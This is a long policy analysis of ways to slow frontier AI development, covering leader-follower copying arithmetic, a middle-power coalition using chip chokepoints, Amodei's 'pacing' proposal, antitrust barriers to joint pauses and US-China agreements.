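Suppose a follower gains 4 points of capability a year from its own research and closes half of its gap with the leader each year by copying. If the leader gains 20 points a year, the follower ends up 32 points behind, also gaining 20 a year. Now the leader stops at 100. The follower, at 68, gains 20 points in the first year, 10 in the second and 5 in the third, which takes it to 103. Without the pause, the leader would have reached 160 by the end of the third year, so the follower has undone only 3 of the 60 points of slowdown, or 5%. After that it has nobody to copy and gains only 4 points a year.

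A follower with stronger research of its own would undo much more of the slowdown. If it gained 15 points a year without copying, it would start only 10 points behind the leader and reach 140 after three years, undoing two thirds of it. Either follower would overtake a leader that stopped for long enough, but the first would advance the frontier far more slowly.

China's developers probably fall somewhere between these two cases. If the computing power needed for a given result falls tenfold every two years, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power should be about two years behind. The best Chinese models are only some months behind. Copying could explain much of the difference, but so could skilled researchers, whom Anthropic calls world-class. American computing power is also split among several rival companies, which use much of it to serve customers, so a Chinese company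 does not need to match the American total to train a comparable model.

The effect on other outsiders would depend on China. A developer elsewhere that lost access to American methods and outputs could copy China's open-weight models instead. If only American companies paused and Chinese companies didn't slow down, that developer would slow down less than the first follower in the example.

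## A coalition without the United States or China

American chip controls would fail without the cooperation of Dutch and Japanese companies, and most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan. None of these places is home to a leading AI developer. They are middle powers, states with real economic or diplomatic weight other than the United States and China. Some advocates of restraint want such countries to act independently and use their position in the chip supply chain to stop either superpower from building superintelligence.

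The argument depends on four claims:

1. Middle powers share an interest in preventing superintelligence.
2. They hold something that the leading countries need.
3. They can act together and stay together under pressure.
4. The leading countries would sooner accept limits than retaliate or find other suppliers.

### Why middle powers might want to stop the race

According to *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, a race between superpowers ends badly for everyone else once AI can do most AI research itself. The country with the best AI would then improve its AI fastest, so its lead could only grow. That country might gain a decisive advantage over every other country, or lose control of its AI systems. A rival that saw itself falling behind might also attack first and start a major war.

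Middle powers have little chance of winning the race to develop frontier AI and can't stop it alone. In past conflicts, many sided with one superpower and hoped it would win, a strategy researchers have called the "Vassal's Wager". If the chosen superpower has an even chance of winning, an 80% chance of avoiding war and an 80% chance of keeping control of what it builds, the wager succeeds 32% of the time. Even then, the ally has no protection if the winner decides to ignore its sovereignty.

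Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, describes a less bleak possibility, in which countries that merely buy AI keep much of the economic gain. To create economic value, companies must combine AI with factories, skilled people and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. If AI companies also compete on price, much of the gain could go to the buyers. A government that believes this will want access to the best models and has little reason to stop their development. But access does not protect it from loss of control. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey point out in *Access is Not Safety* that a country can use a model without any say in how the developer trains it.

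Governments also have to recognise the shared interest. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers underestimate how far and how fast AI is advancing. In 2026 many of them called for tests and common standards, but none of the agreements they signed commits them to preventing superintelligence.

### The 2025 proposal

In 2025 the same researchers proposed a binding agreement through which middle powers would prevent anyone, superpowers included, from developing superintelligence. Members would accept a verification system with chip registers and limits on training, like the one Scher and colleagues designed. Such a system is good at finding secret violations, but a superpower that refused to join would be training its models openly, so most of the new proposal is about how to make it stop.

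Members would begin by controlling exports of AI hardware and software to all non-members and restricting imports of non-members' AI services. The drafters cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents for treating non-members differently.

If a country outside the agreement moved on to more dangerous research, members would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally cut the country off economically. The agreement would list the red lines and the response to each in advance, so outsiders would know the consequences of crossing them. Because all members would respond together, any retaliation would fall on the whole group.

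The last measure is military. Members would recognise extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would let them claim a right of self-defence. The rationale is that two nuclear powers can deter each other indefinitely, but a country that automates AI research might gain a lead that nobody can ever close. Other governments would probably dispute the legal claim, because the UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

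None of the agreement's terms would take effect until its signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Countries could therefore sign early to show they were willing, without provoking a superpower while the coalition was still weak.

The population condition is harder to meet. The European Union and Britain together have about a fifth of world output but only about 6% of the world's people. Adding India would bring the group to roughly 24% of both, but India did not sign even the Call for Control. Without India, the coalition would need most of the rich democracies plus several large countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria.

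The drafters expect the coalition to keep growing once it starts, because each new member deprives outsiders of another market and another supplier, which gives them more reason to join. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other, which would then face nearly the whole world.

### Compared with a climate club

Both this plan and Nordhaus's climate club use trade penalties to make joining worthwhile, and both need a minimum size before the penalties work. The activation rule addresses the problem of reaching that size and resembles the minimum-vote rule that improved results in Barrett and Dannenberg's trade experiment.

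Nordhaus's tariff is modest and the same for every outsider, whatever it emits. The middle powers' penalties would instead rise with the danger of what the outsider was doing, with no upper limit. This design is sensible because modest tariffs failed in Nordhaus's model once restraint became expensive, and AI restraint would be very expensive from the start.

A steeper penalty also costs more to impose. A 2% tariff does little harm to the country that levies it, but an embargo on the United States would severely damage most economies in Europe and Asia. Nordhaus also counted on large economies joining the same club, whereas a coalition of middle powers would start without the two largest.

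MIRI's plan, which has the United States and China as founders, would also reward countries that join later with access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses. Middle powers would have much less computing power to share, so their agreement relies more on punishment.

### Who holds the chokepoints

ASML has the strongest position of any company outside the United States and China because it is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, quotes a description of how the machines work. Lasers hit tiny droplets of molten tin 60,000 times a second and turn them into plasma fifty times hotter than the surface of the sun. Mirrors made by the German company Zeiss collect the plasma's ultraviolet light and direct it onto the chip's blueprint. A constant stream of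 hydrogen keeps the tin off the mirrors.

Further along the chain, MIRI notes, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all AI processors in only a couple of plants. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron dominate high-bandwidth memory. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes chipmaking machines, and other Japanese companies supply most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines print on.

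| | What it controls | How it depends on the United States | 2026 declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | The only extreme ultraviolet machines | NATO defence; ASML's light sources come from California | Signed the Paris Call; was due to sign the San Francisco Declaration |
| Taiwan | Nearly all AI processors | Arms and possible help against China; mostly American customers | Signed neither of these |
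| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | American troops; an American rival in memory | Signed the San Francisco Declaration |
| Japan | Chipmaking machines and materials | American troops and nuclear protection | Signed the San Francisco Declaration |

All four rely on American military protection to some degree, Taiwan most of all.

A further weakness is that ASML depends on American parts. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains that US rules already cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. If the Dutch government blocked sales of ASML's machines for use in America, Washington could cut off the supply of light sources, leaving ASML unable to complete machines for any customer.

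Chokepoints also differ in how many suppliers have to refuse. If South Korea withheld memory, Micron could still sell some at higher prices, but no other country could fill the gap if the Netherlands withheld ASML's machines. ASML's largest customers for these machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, however, so a Dutch refusal aimed at American AI companies would first hurt two other coalition members unless they had agreed to it.

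An embargo that stopped all new chips might set American developers back about 14 months. This estimate assumes that they would otherwise double their computing power every year, and that the computing power needed for a given result keeps falling tenfold every two years. Without an embargo, in two years they would have the equivalent of 40 times today's computing power. With one, they would have the equivalent of ten times, and would need about three years and two months to reach 40. The delay would be longer if a shortage of chips also slowed research on algorithms. It would be shorter if the companies had stockpiled chips or could use TSMC's factory in Arizona. An embargo on machines alone would take longer to have an effect, because chip factories would keep running the machines they already own.

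### Pressure on each member

The most obvious American response would be to pressure the coalition's members one at a time. Brookings expects that even a much milder middle-power project, one that only built up its members' own industry, could provoke Washington. The United States could attach conditions to licences for advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, bring up security ties or use its powers over semiconductor trade. Europe has already yielded to this kind of pressure. According to CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), commitments made to avoid American tariffs and export controls, including promises to buy large volumes of American AI chips, will keep shaping European AI policy.

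A draft letter from the US State Department, reported in August 2026, shows how the United States might put pressure on a rival coalition. Under the draft, countries that join the American-led Pax Silica partnership could not belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was probably a Chinese-led AI organisation with 29 founding members, but Brookings points out that the wording could also cover a group of middle powers with no link to China. It is not publicly known whether the department will send the letter.

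China could retaliate as well. Farrell relays a warning that Beijing might withhold rare-earth metals if ASML stopped selling it older machines, which a bill in the US Congress would require.

Members would also lose access to the best AI models. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic gave European organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model, which can find flaws in critical software. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off every foreign national. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until the government lifted the order on 1 July. No ally had provoked the order, and a government that had embargoed American companies could expect to be cut off for longer. The agreement's own restrictions on foreign AI services would also block members from much of what those companies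 sell.

The drafters accept that their first version did not deal with the objection about bilateral pressure, and they suggest very heavy penalties for members that leave. But the same penalties would make a cautious government less willing to join. Their more persuasive reply is that the coalition needs members whose leaders truly fear superintelligence, including the chance that one superpower uses it to dominate everyone permanently. Such a government would be hard to sway with trade concessions, which are worth little to a country that expects to lose its independence, but few governments hold that belief today.

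The proposal spreads retaliation among members but does nothing about lost sales, which would fall mostly on the chokepoint holders. Suppose ten countries take part and each values the lower risk at 3. The embargo costs the Netherlands 8 and each of the others 1. The group gains 13 in total, but the Netherlands loses 5 and would refuse. If each of the other nine pays it 1, the Netherlands gains 4 and the others still gain 1 each. When governments closed coal plants early, they learned to pay the companies and regions that could block the closures, and an AI coalition would probably have to do the same for ASML and TSMC.

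Middle powers have made agreements with one another to work around the United States and China, and the Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* presents a database of them. These agreements do not confront the superpowers, however. In April 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised to work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, but said this should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

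### Would the leaders yield?

Whether a superpower gives in depends on how much it fears its own technology. In the earlier example, a developer gained 10 from racing and lost 30 in a disaster, so it held back only if it put the chance of disaster above one in three. If a coalition's penalties would take away 4 from a developer that raced, that threshold falls to one in five. If the developer expects lasting dominance and values racing at 25, the same penalties lower the threshold from 83% to 70%, so they are much less likely to change its decision.

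*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related result for superpowers under no outside pressure. In its model, a moratorium serves a state's own interest once the state thinks loss of control would be harmful enough. The paper also cites evidence that people around the world increasingly see superintelligence as a risk. Penalties and persuasion would therefore work together, since a government already partly convinced of the danger would need only a small penalty to accept a moratorium.

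Critics object that if American or Chinese leaders believe superintelligence is two to five years away, they will accept enormous economic losses for a chance to get there first. The drafters agree, and say this is why the plan includes the right of self-defence. One of them would be surprised if members never had to use any of the conditional measures. The drafters think economic measures could slow the superpowers enough for middle powers to prepare a serious military deterrent.

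Deterrence is the weakest part of their case. In an earlier paper, they considered whether a middle power with nuclear weapons could deter dangerous AI development. They judged the threat very unreliable, because the red line would be vague and the only response would be catastrophic. A coalition would have more options, such as sabotage or strikes on data centres, but it would still be threatening a nuclear-armed superpower over research that the superpower disputes is dangerous.

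A superpower could also replace its suppliers. According to the earlier paper, the United States and China would be able to build domestic supply chains within a handful of years. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building up its own supply, as Liu (2026) recounts in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*. Extreme ultraviolet machines are much harder to copy than chemicals, so an embargo on them might last longer, but each refusal to sell gives the embargoed country another reason to try to build its own.

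Or Washington might try to take control of the supplier. Farrell describes a scenario by European researchers in which the Pentagon comes to see losing control over ASML's machines as a threat on the scale of nuclear proliferation, and the United States demands a share in running the company. "I don't want to be choked," ASML vice-president Benschop said when asked about the company's status as a chokepoint.

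Farrell's broader objection is that countries which build up chokepoints for their own safety frighten others into doing the same, until all are less secure. Brookings likewise advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to treat their position as leverage. Both objections matter less if the alternative is a real risk of extinction, so they will convince mainly those who doubt that risk.

### Trading the leverage for access

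Most of those who advise middle powers want them to use the same chokepoints for purposes other than restraining AI development. Forethought recommends that they help the United States stay ahead of China in return for continued access to frontier AI and military technology. Middle powers would host data centres, invest in AI companies and supply chips. To make the bargain hold, they would keep open the option of selling chips and machines to China if Washington cut them off. Later they might ask for a way to disable American data centres if the United States broke its promise. Forethought also suggests demanding a slowdown if one country nears total dominance, but thinks that the United States might refuse and that any pause would be temporary.

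Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, explains that the importance of this leverage depends on how fast AI improves and how far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States will have the means and motive to ration access, and countries with a place in the supply chain can bargain. If cheap models are nearly as good, countries can do without American ones.

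The United Arab Emirates has already traded its capital and energy for access to advanced models, becoming the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data centre project, according to Chatham House. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, proposes that middle powers use their chokepoints jointly to bargain for access, since this would cost far less than building their own models.

On the European side, Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects to the idea that Europe should give almost anything, including energy and permits for American cloud companies, in exchange for American models.

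Access deals are worse for restraint than no policy. They would keep chips flowing to the leading developers, supply them with more sites and money, and give allied governments a stake in the developers' success. A government can't easily threaten to withhold machines it has promised in exchange for access to a model.

### Building a frontier model together

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) sets out another plan, for mid-sized economies that it calls "AI bridge powers". By combining their chips, energy, data and researchers, these countries could challenge the leaders. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey suggest starting with a few countries that share costs, access and decisions, and adding others as the institutions mature. Sweden, for example, could contribute low-carbon electricity and skilled researchers, and others could contribute more chips.

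Distributed training makes the idea more practical. It lets data centres in different countries work on one training run, so no single site needs all the chips and power. Engineers have not yet shown that the newest methods work at the scale of the largest models. The coalition would also still be limited by the total number of chips its members have, and Europe has about a tenth of America's operating AI computing power.

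In a podcast episode written up by Reed, Leicht puts the cost of trying to catch up at around $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. Brookings expects five American technology companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, much of it on AI. Forethought advises against the attempt because catching up seems so hard, and Brookings prefers a narrower effort in industrial AI, where manufacturing countries have useful data. Even that would leave them dependent on American technology. Japan's Noetra project, for instance, plans to use about 27,500 American-designed Nvidia chips.

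A joint model could increase the risk of catastrophe by adding another developer. In the earlier example, five developers together had a 35% risk of catastrophe. Adding a sixth that is as careful as the followers, with a 2% risk of its own, raises the total to 37%. If the sixth reaches the frontier and becomes as risky as the leader, the total is 55%. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that a group of democracies could put safety ahead of the commercial race, but accept that a partnership would not do so automatically. The group might also learn enough about training to judge other developers' claims. But a joint model is an unpromising way to slow AI, since the group's members would be spending hundreds of billions of dollars to join the race.

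### Shaping the rules

The remaining strategy is to set conditions for companies that want to sell in middle powers' markets. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a place that hosts no frontier developer but can influence how companies deploy models and what they must prove about them. Brookings agrees that access to the European market has changed how large American companies behave, but warns that regulation without independent capability lets countries manage their dependence but not end it.

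Some countries work as brokers instead. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) examines how South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments, side with different powers on different issues and help rival systems agree on norms. Britain may try something similar when it chairs the G20. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the support of the United States and China.

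Rules for deployment have a gap that matters for the most dangerous systems. If a company uses its strongest model only internally, European conditions on sales do not apply to that model. But standards cost little and need no confrontation, so they are the most likely of these strategies to happen. They would also give a later coalition tests and definitions on which to base its red lines.

### The nearest coal case

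No coal alliance has tried to force a large user to stop. The closest parallel is governments' promises to stop financing coal plants abroad, because those governments withheld something that other countries wanted. That could affect countries that needed foreign loans to build plants, but it gave the governments no control over China or India, which could pay for their own plants and mine most of their own coal.

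Neither the United States nor China can yet make the most advanced chips without foreign machines, so middle powers have leverage over them that coal coalitions never had over China. The history of those coalitions provides no evidence of how long this leverage would last or whether a superpower would yield to it.

The coalition's likely membership would look more like that of the Fossil Fuel Treaty campaign, most of whose supporters produce little fuel. Governments with no chip industry could sign an AI embargo at little direct cost. The Netherlands and Taiwan would be in Ghana's position, as the members whose exports the agreement would restrict. Taiwan would also have to defy the United States, which it counts on for protection against China.

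## A coalition led by the United States, with or without China

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American companies, so the United States can slow the leading developers with its own laws, without first persuading Dutch or Taiwanese suppliers to help. How much time that would gain depends mostly on China. If only democracies slow down, Chinese developers will probably catch up. If China slows down too, the closest developers outside the coalition are much further behind, but each government needs to know that the other is keeping its word.

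### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026, Amodei published the best-known plan for democracies to slow AI development together. Under this plan, which Amodei calls "pacing", companies would continue development but take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. One reason for the proposal was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. The other was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Amodei writes that this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026, and that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

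1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders, for example from the testing organisation METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check training processes as well as finished models, and report incidents. Banks already work with government supervisors on their premises.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
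3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments and to verify that they comply.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Parekh (2026) summarises how the rest would work in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Amodei would prefer regulation that covers every American frontier developer, so that no company loses business by slowing down. The limits would depend on what a model can do. For example, a model able to break out of common sandboxes, the sealed environments where developers test software, would need certified alignment properties before release. Amodei considers limits on computing power easier to game, but Scher and colleagues base their plan on them.

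*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation to go with these steps. The most specific rule is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve the next ones. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on itself.

Support for slowing down goes beyond the chief executives who backed Amodei. Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies have signed a letter asking the government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, disagreed with the call to slow down, and Parekh agreed with him.

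### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law makes the second step risky for the companies. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering any justification. An agreement between rivals to produce less is a standard example, and a joint pause looks very much like one.

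The features that would make a pause work also make it harder to defend in court. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. It notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models until they meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

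- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk, but also no assurance that the others will pause.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. One company's failed test would still stop another company's work, though.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, the risk is much higher. Duties to notify, inspections and penalties for cheating would all help a plaintiff to prove that the agreement exists.

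Courts might not accept safety as a defence. An association of engineers once told the Supreme Court that competition on price would endanger the public, and the court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not customers. But even a company that eventually won could spend years in court, facing claims for triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who do not have to follow federal policy.

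A law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds would largely solve the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That may be true of shared testing, but Felstead's analysis suggests that a binding pause is the hardest case under antitrust law.

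AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Some senators, however, tried to add an exemption to a defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still contained debate over whether a joint slowdown needs special protection.

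The suspicion is reasonable, since leading companies could also use limits they set together to keep smaller rivals out. A law covering every frontier developer would leave less room for this than an exemption would, because legislators would set the terms.

### Whether a bloc of democracies can run global rules

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026) doubts that a group of democracies can govern a global risk. Ryan criticises Amodei's earlier proposal, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that democracies coordinate their regulation, share advanced chips among themselves and restrict their adversaries' access. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people in every country, whichever bloc their government belonged to.

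Ryan thinks that rules for such a risk need verification and legitimacy, and that a closed group will struggle with both. Inspectors need access to the sites where the risks are, including those in rival states. Governments are also more likely to comply with rules they helped to write. Developing countries often have weak health systems and cyber defences, yet they appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits. The nuclear age produced alliances, but also the Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, both designed for rivals as well as friends. Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verifying frontier AI, and a body broader than any coalition to certify the most dangerous systems.

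The point about verification is correct for China, because evaluators inside Anthropic or OpenAI cannot report what happens in a Chinese data centre. But that is no reason for democracies to leave their own companies unchecked, and the September essay includes talks with rivals as its third step. Inspections with rivals are also difficult to arrange, as Ryan acknowledges. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention after a decade of negotiations.

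The legitimacy argument matters less while so few countries have frontier developers. Two rich governments founded the coal alliance and 65 have joined it, while leaving coal was expensive for most of the large coal users that stayed out. Legitimacy would matter more as training became cheaper and the coalition needed many more governments to enforce its rules.

### How far the leader can slow down

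Other critics think a slowdown would give away the American lead. Leavy (2026) makes this charge in the title of *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei accepts a version of the argument. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese projects, because otherwise the Chinese projects could pull ahead.

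Progress can be measured in months at the pace before any slowdown. If outsiders start G months behind and move at speed v while the coalition moves at speed s, the gap closes by v − s each month, so outsiders catch up after G / (v − s) months.

If outsiders are six months behind and keep going at full speed (v = 1) while the coalition halves its speed (s = 0.5), they catch up after 12 months. The coalition has then made six months of progress instead of 12, so the frontier is six months behind where it would have been. If the coalition stops completely, outsiders catch up after six months, and the delay is again six months. As long as outsiders do not slow down, the total delay equals the lead, however much the coalition slows.

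Outsiders that copy the leader would slow down with it. If half of their progress at full speed comes from copying, they slow to 75% of full speed when the coalition moves at half speed. They then need 24 months to catch up, and the delay doubles to 12 months. In general, if a share c of outsiders' progress comes from copying, the coalition can delay the frontier by G / (1 − c) months.

| Coalition's speed | Outsiders' speed | Months until they catch up | Delay to the frontier (months) |
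|---|---|---|---|
| **No copying** | | | |
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 30 | 6 |
| **Half of progress copied** | | | |
| 0 | 0.5 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 24 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 60 | 12 |

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would need roughly six months to catch up if the United States paused alone. In November 2026 Parekh put the lead at nine months. Using nine months instead of six would raise every result in the table by half.

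The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 9% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips but not those that Chinese companies rent abroad. If Europe has about a tenth as much as America, the American share cannot have been much above 80%, and it was lower if Japan, the Gulf states and others own a substantial amount. Chinese models are still only months behind, which may be partly due to copying.

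Amodei therefore wants to combine the slowdown with tighter chip controls and action against smuggling, remote access to chips, copying of model outputs and theft of weights. These measures raise G or lower v in the formula, which would give the coalition more time.

The November proposals would use up only part of the lead. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every model improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If Chinese developers did not slow down, a six-month lead would shrink to between 1 and 2.5 months by the second milestone. Anthropic's 14-day version, if a company kept to it throughout, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively.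 These figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

Lifland thinks such delays would help but are far too short, because making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence requires many years of slower development, which the American lead cannot provide. A nine-month lead would give the coalition five years only if 85% of outsiders' progress came from copying. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and in November he mentioned international coordination only sparingly. How long democracies need depends on how hard the safety problem is, and Lifland and Amodei disagree about that much more than about the size of the lead.

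### What the formula leaves out

The formula holds both speeds constant, but recursive self-improvement would change them. If AI tools doubled the outsiders' speed to 2 while the coalition moved at 0.5, a six-month gap would close in four months instead of 12. An outsider that stole a leading model's weights would close most of the gap at once.

A coalition would also want to keep some of its lead after a delay. If the American government insisted on staying three months ahead, a six-month lead would allow a delay of only three months, or six if half of outsiders' progress came from copying the coalition.

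A single number for the lead may be misleading too. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks what a lead consists of. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals, and a drone force needs minerals, factories and trained crews as well as software. A Chinese model that matched the American ones on a benchmark would therefore not immediately give China military dominance. China could also gain an advantage in one field, such as cyberattacks, while still behind overall.

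A larger lead would give the coalition more room to slow down, but it would also give China more reason to feel threatened. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Telling Beijing about the slowdown and allowing it some verification might ease that fear. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help, but only if China believed their reports.

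### If the United States and China agree

An agreement that included China would remove the coalition's closest competitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China both stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. In the formula, G rises from six months to about 24. If the two countries also kept chips from outsiders and cut the outsiders' speed to a quarter, catching up would take about eight years.

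MIRI's plan has four ways to deal with countries outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all of them to join, because the two superpowers could offer security and access to computing power, and press reluctant governments with sanctions. Members would refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to countries that stayed out. Those countries could not easily rent computing power from members, because every large group of chips in a member state would be in a monitored facility. If all this failed, members could use sanctions, visa bans and finally "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a dangerous project.

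The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would also have to refuse sales, because Washington and Beijing do not control every chokepoint. Their cooperation should be easier to secure than in a coalition of middle powers, because American pressure would push them towards the agreement instead of away from it.

The last of MIRI's measures is a form of deterrence, which works only if outsiders believe that members would act. Scher and colleagues are vague about how members would act, and the threat would be least credible against a nuclear-armed state such as Russia.

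The plan leaves existing chips in place, which makes this harder because other countries would have little time to respond if a government seized them. In the earlier smuggling example, about 130,000 H100s were enough to train a dangerous model in three months. If a government seized that many, other countries would have only those three months to find out, agree on a response and carry it out. Scher and colleagues think the same government might need a decade or more to train such a model if members had destroyed the chips and the factories that make them. Their plan keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and it relies on verification and political will to make up for the shorter warning.

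Better algorithms would weaken controls on chips just as they weaken compute limits, and progress can come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing power needed for a given capability 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of normal progress. If a researcher in a country outside the agreement made another such advance, members could have very little warning. They could try to recruit the few thousand or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills, but they could not inspect those who refused.

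Critics also worry that a government with the power to register chips and track researchers could abuse it. Scher and colleagues reply that racing is worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence with hardly any public oversight. This reply holds only if the agreement prevents a state from developing superintelligence in secret. If the agreement failed, that state might have both the surveillance powers and superintelligence.

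The main obstacle is still that neither government is willing. Scher and colleagues therefore proposed building up to a full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. They hope that a leader who believed the risk of human extinction was even 10% would go further. But as the earlier example of a developer and its own model showed, a 10% risk does not always make a competitor stop, especially one that expects to gain lasting dominance.

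### The Manhattan Trap

Some American advisers draw the opposite conclusion from the same technology. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to reach human-level AI first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for such a race also show why it would be a mistake. They accept its supporters' premises and follow them through:

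1. Superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For this to be true, it must improve military power very suddenly, since rivals could match gradual gains, and it must defeat nuclear deterrence.
2. States act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would do. A government that didn't understand it would have no reason to race.
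3. A rival would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories to stop it. The United States could avoid this only if the rival did not understand the danger, the project stayed secret or the rival expected to win. The first case contradicts the second premise. Secrecy is probably impossible at the necessary scale, and if the rival expects to win, the United States cannot count on winning.
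4. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. The sudden improvement in the first premise is the situation in which loss of control is most likely, and racing leaves less time for safety work.
5. Even a controlled system would give the people in charge enormous power at home. The United States might win the race and lose the democracy that it was trying to protect.

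Each state would therefore prefer that nobody raced, and would race only if it expected others to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. It has the same structure as the assurance game in which a developer holds back as long as its rivals do. The solution is then to give each state a way to confirm that the others are holding back.

The argument works against people who hold both premises, but it does not apply to a government that rejects the first. If the benefits of AI spread gradually through factories, hospitals and armies, a lead of some months is valuable and no rival has a reason to bomb a data centre. A government may then keep scaling for ordinary economic reasons and still produce a system it cannot control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that loss of control is, so their paper gives that government little reason to slow down.

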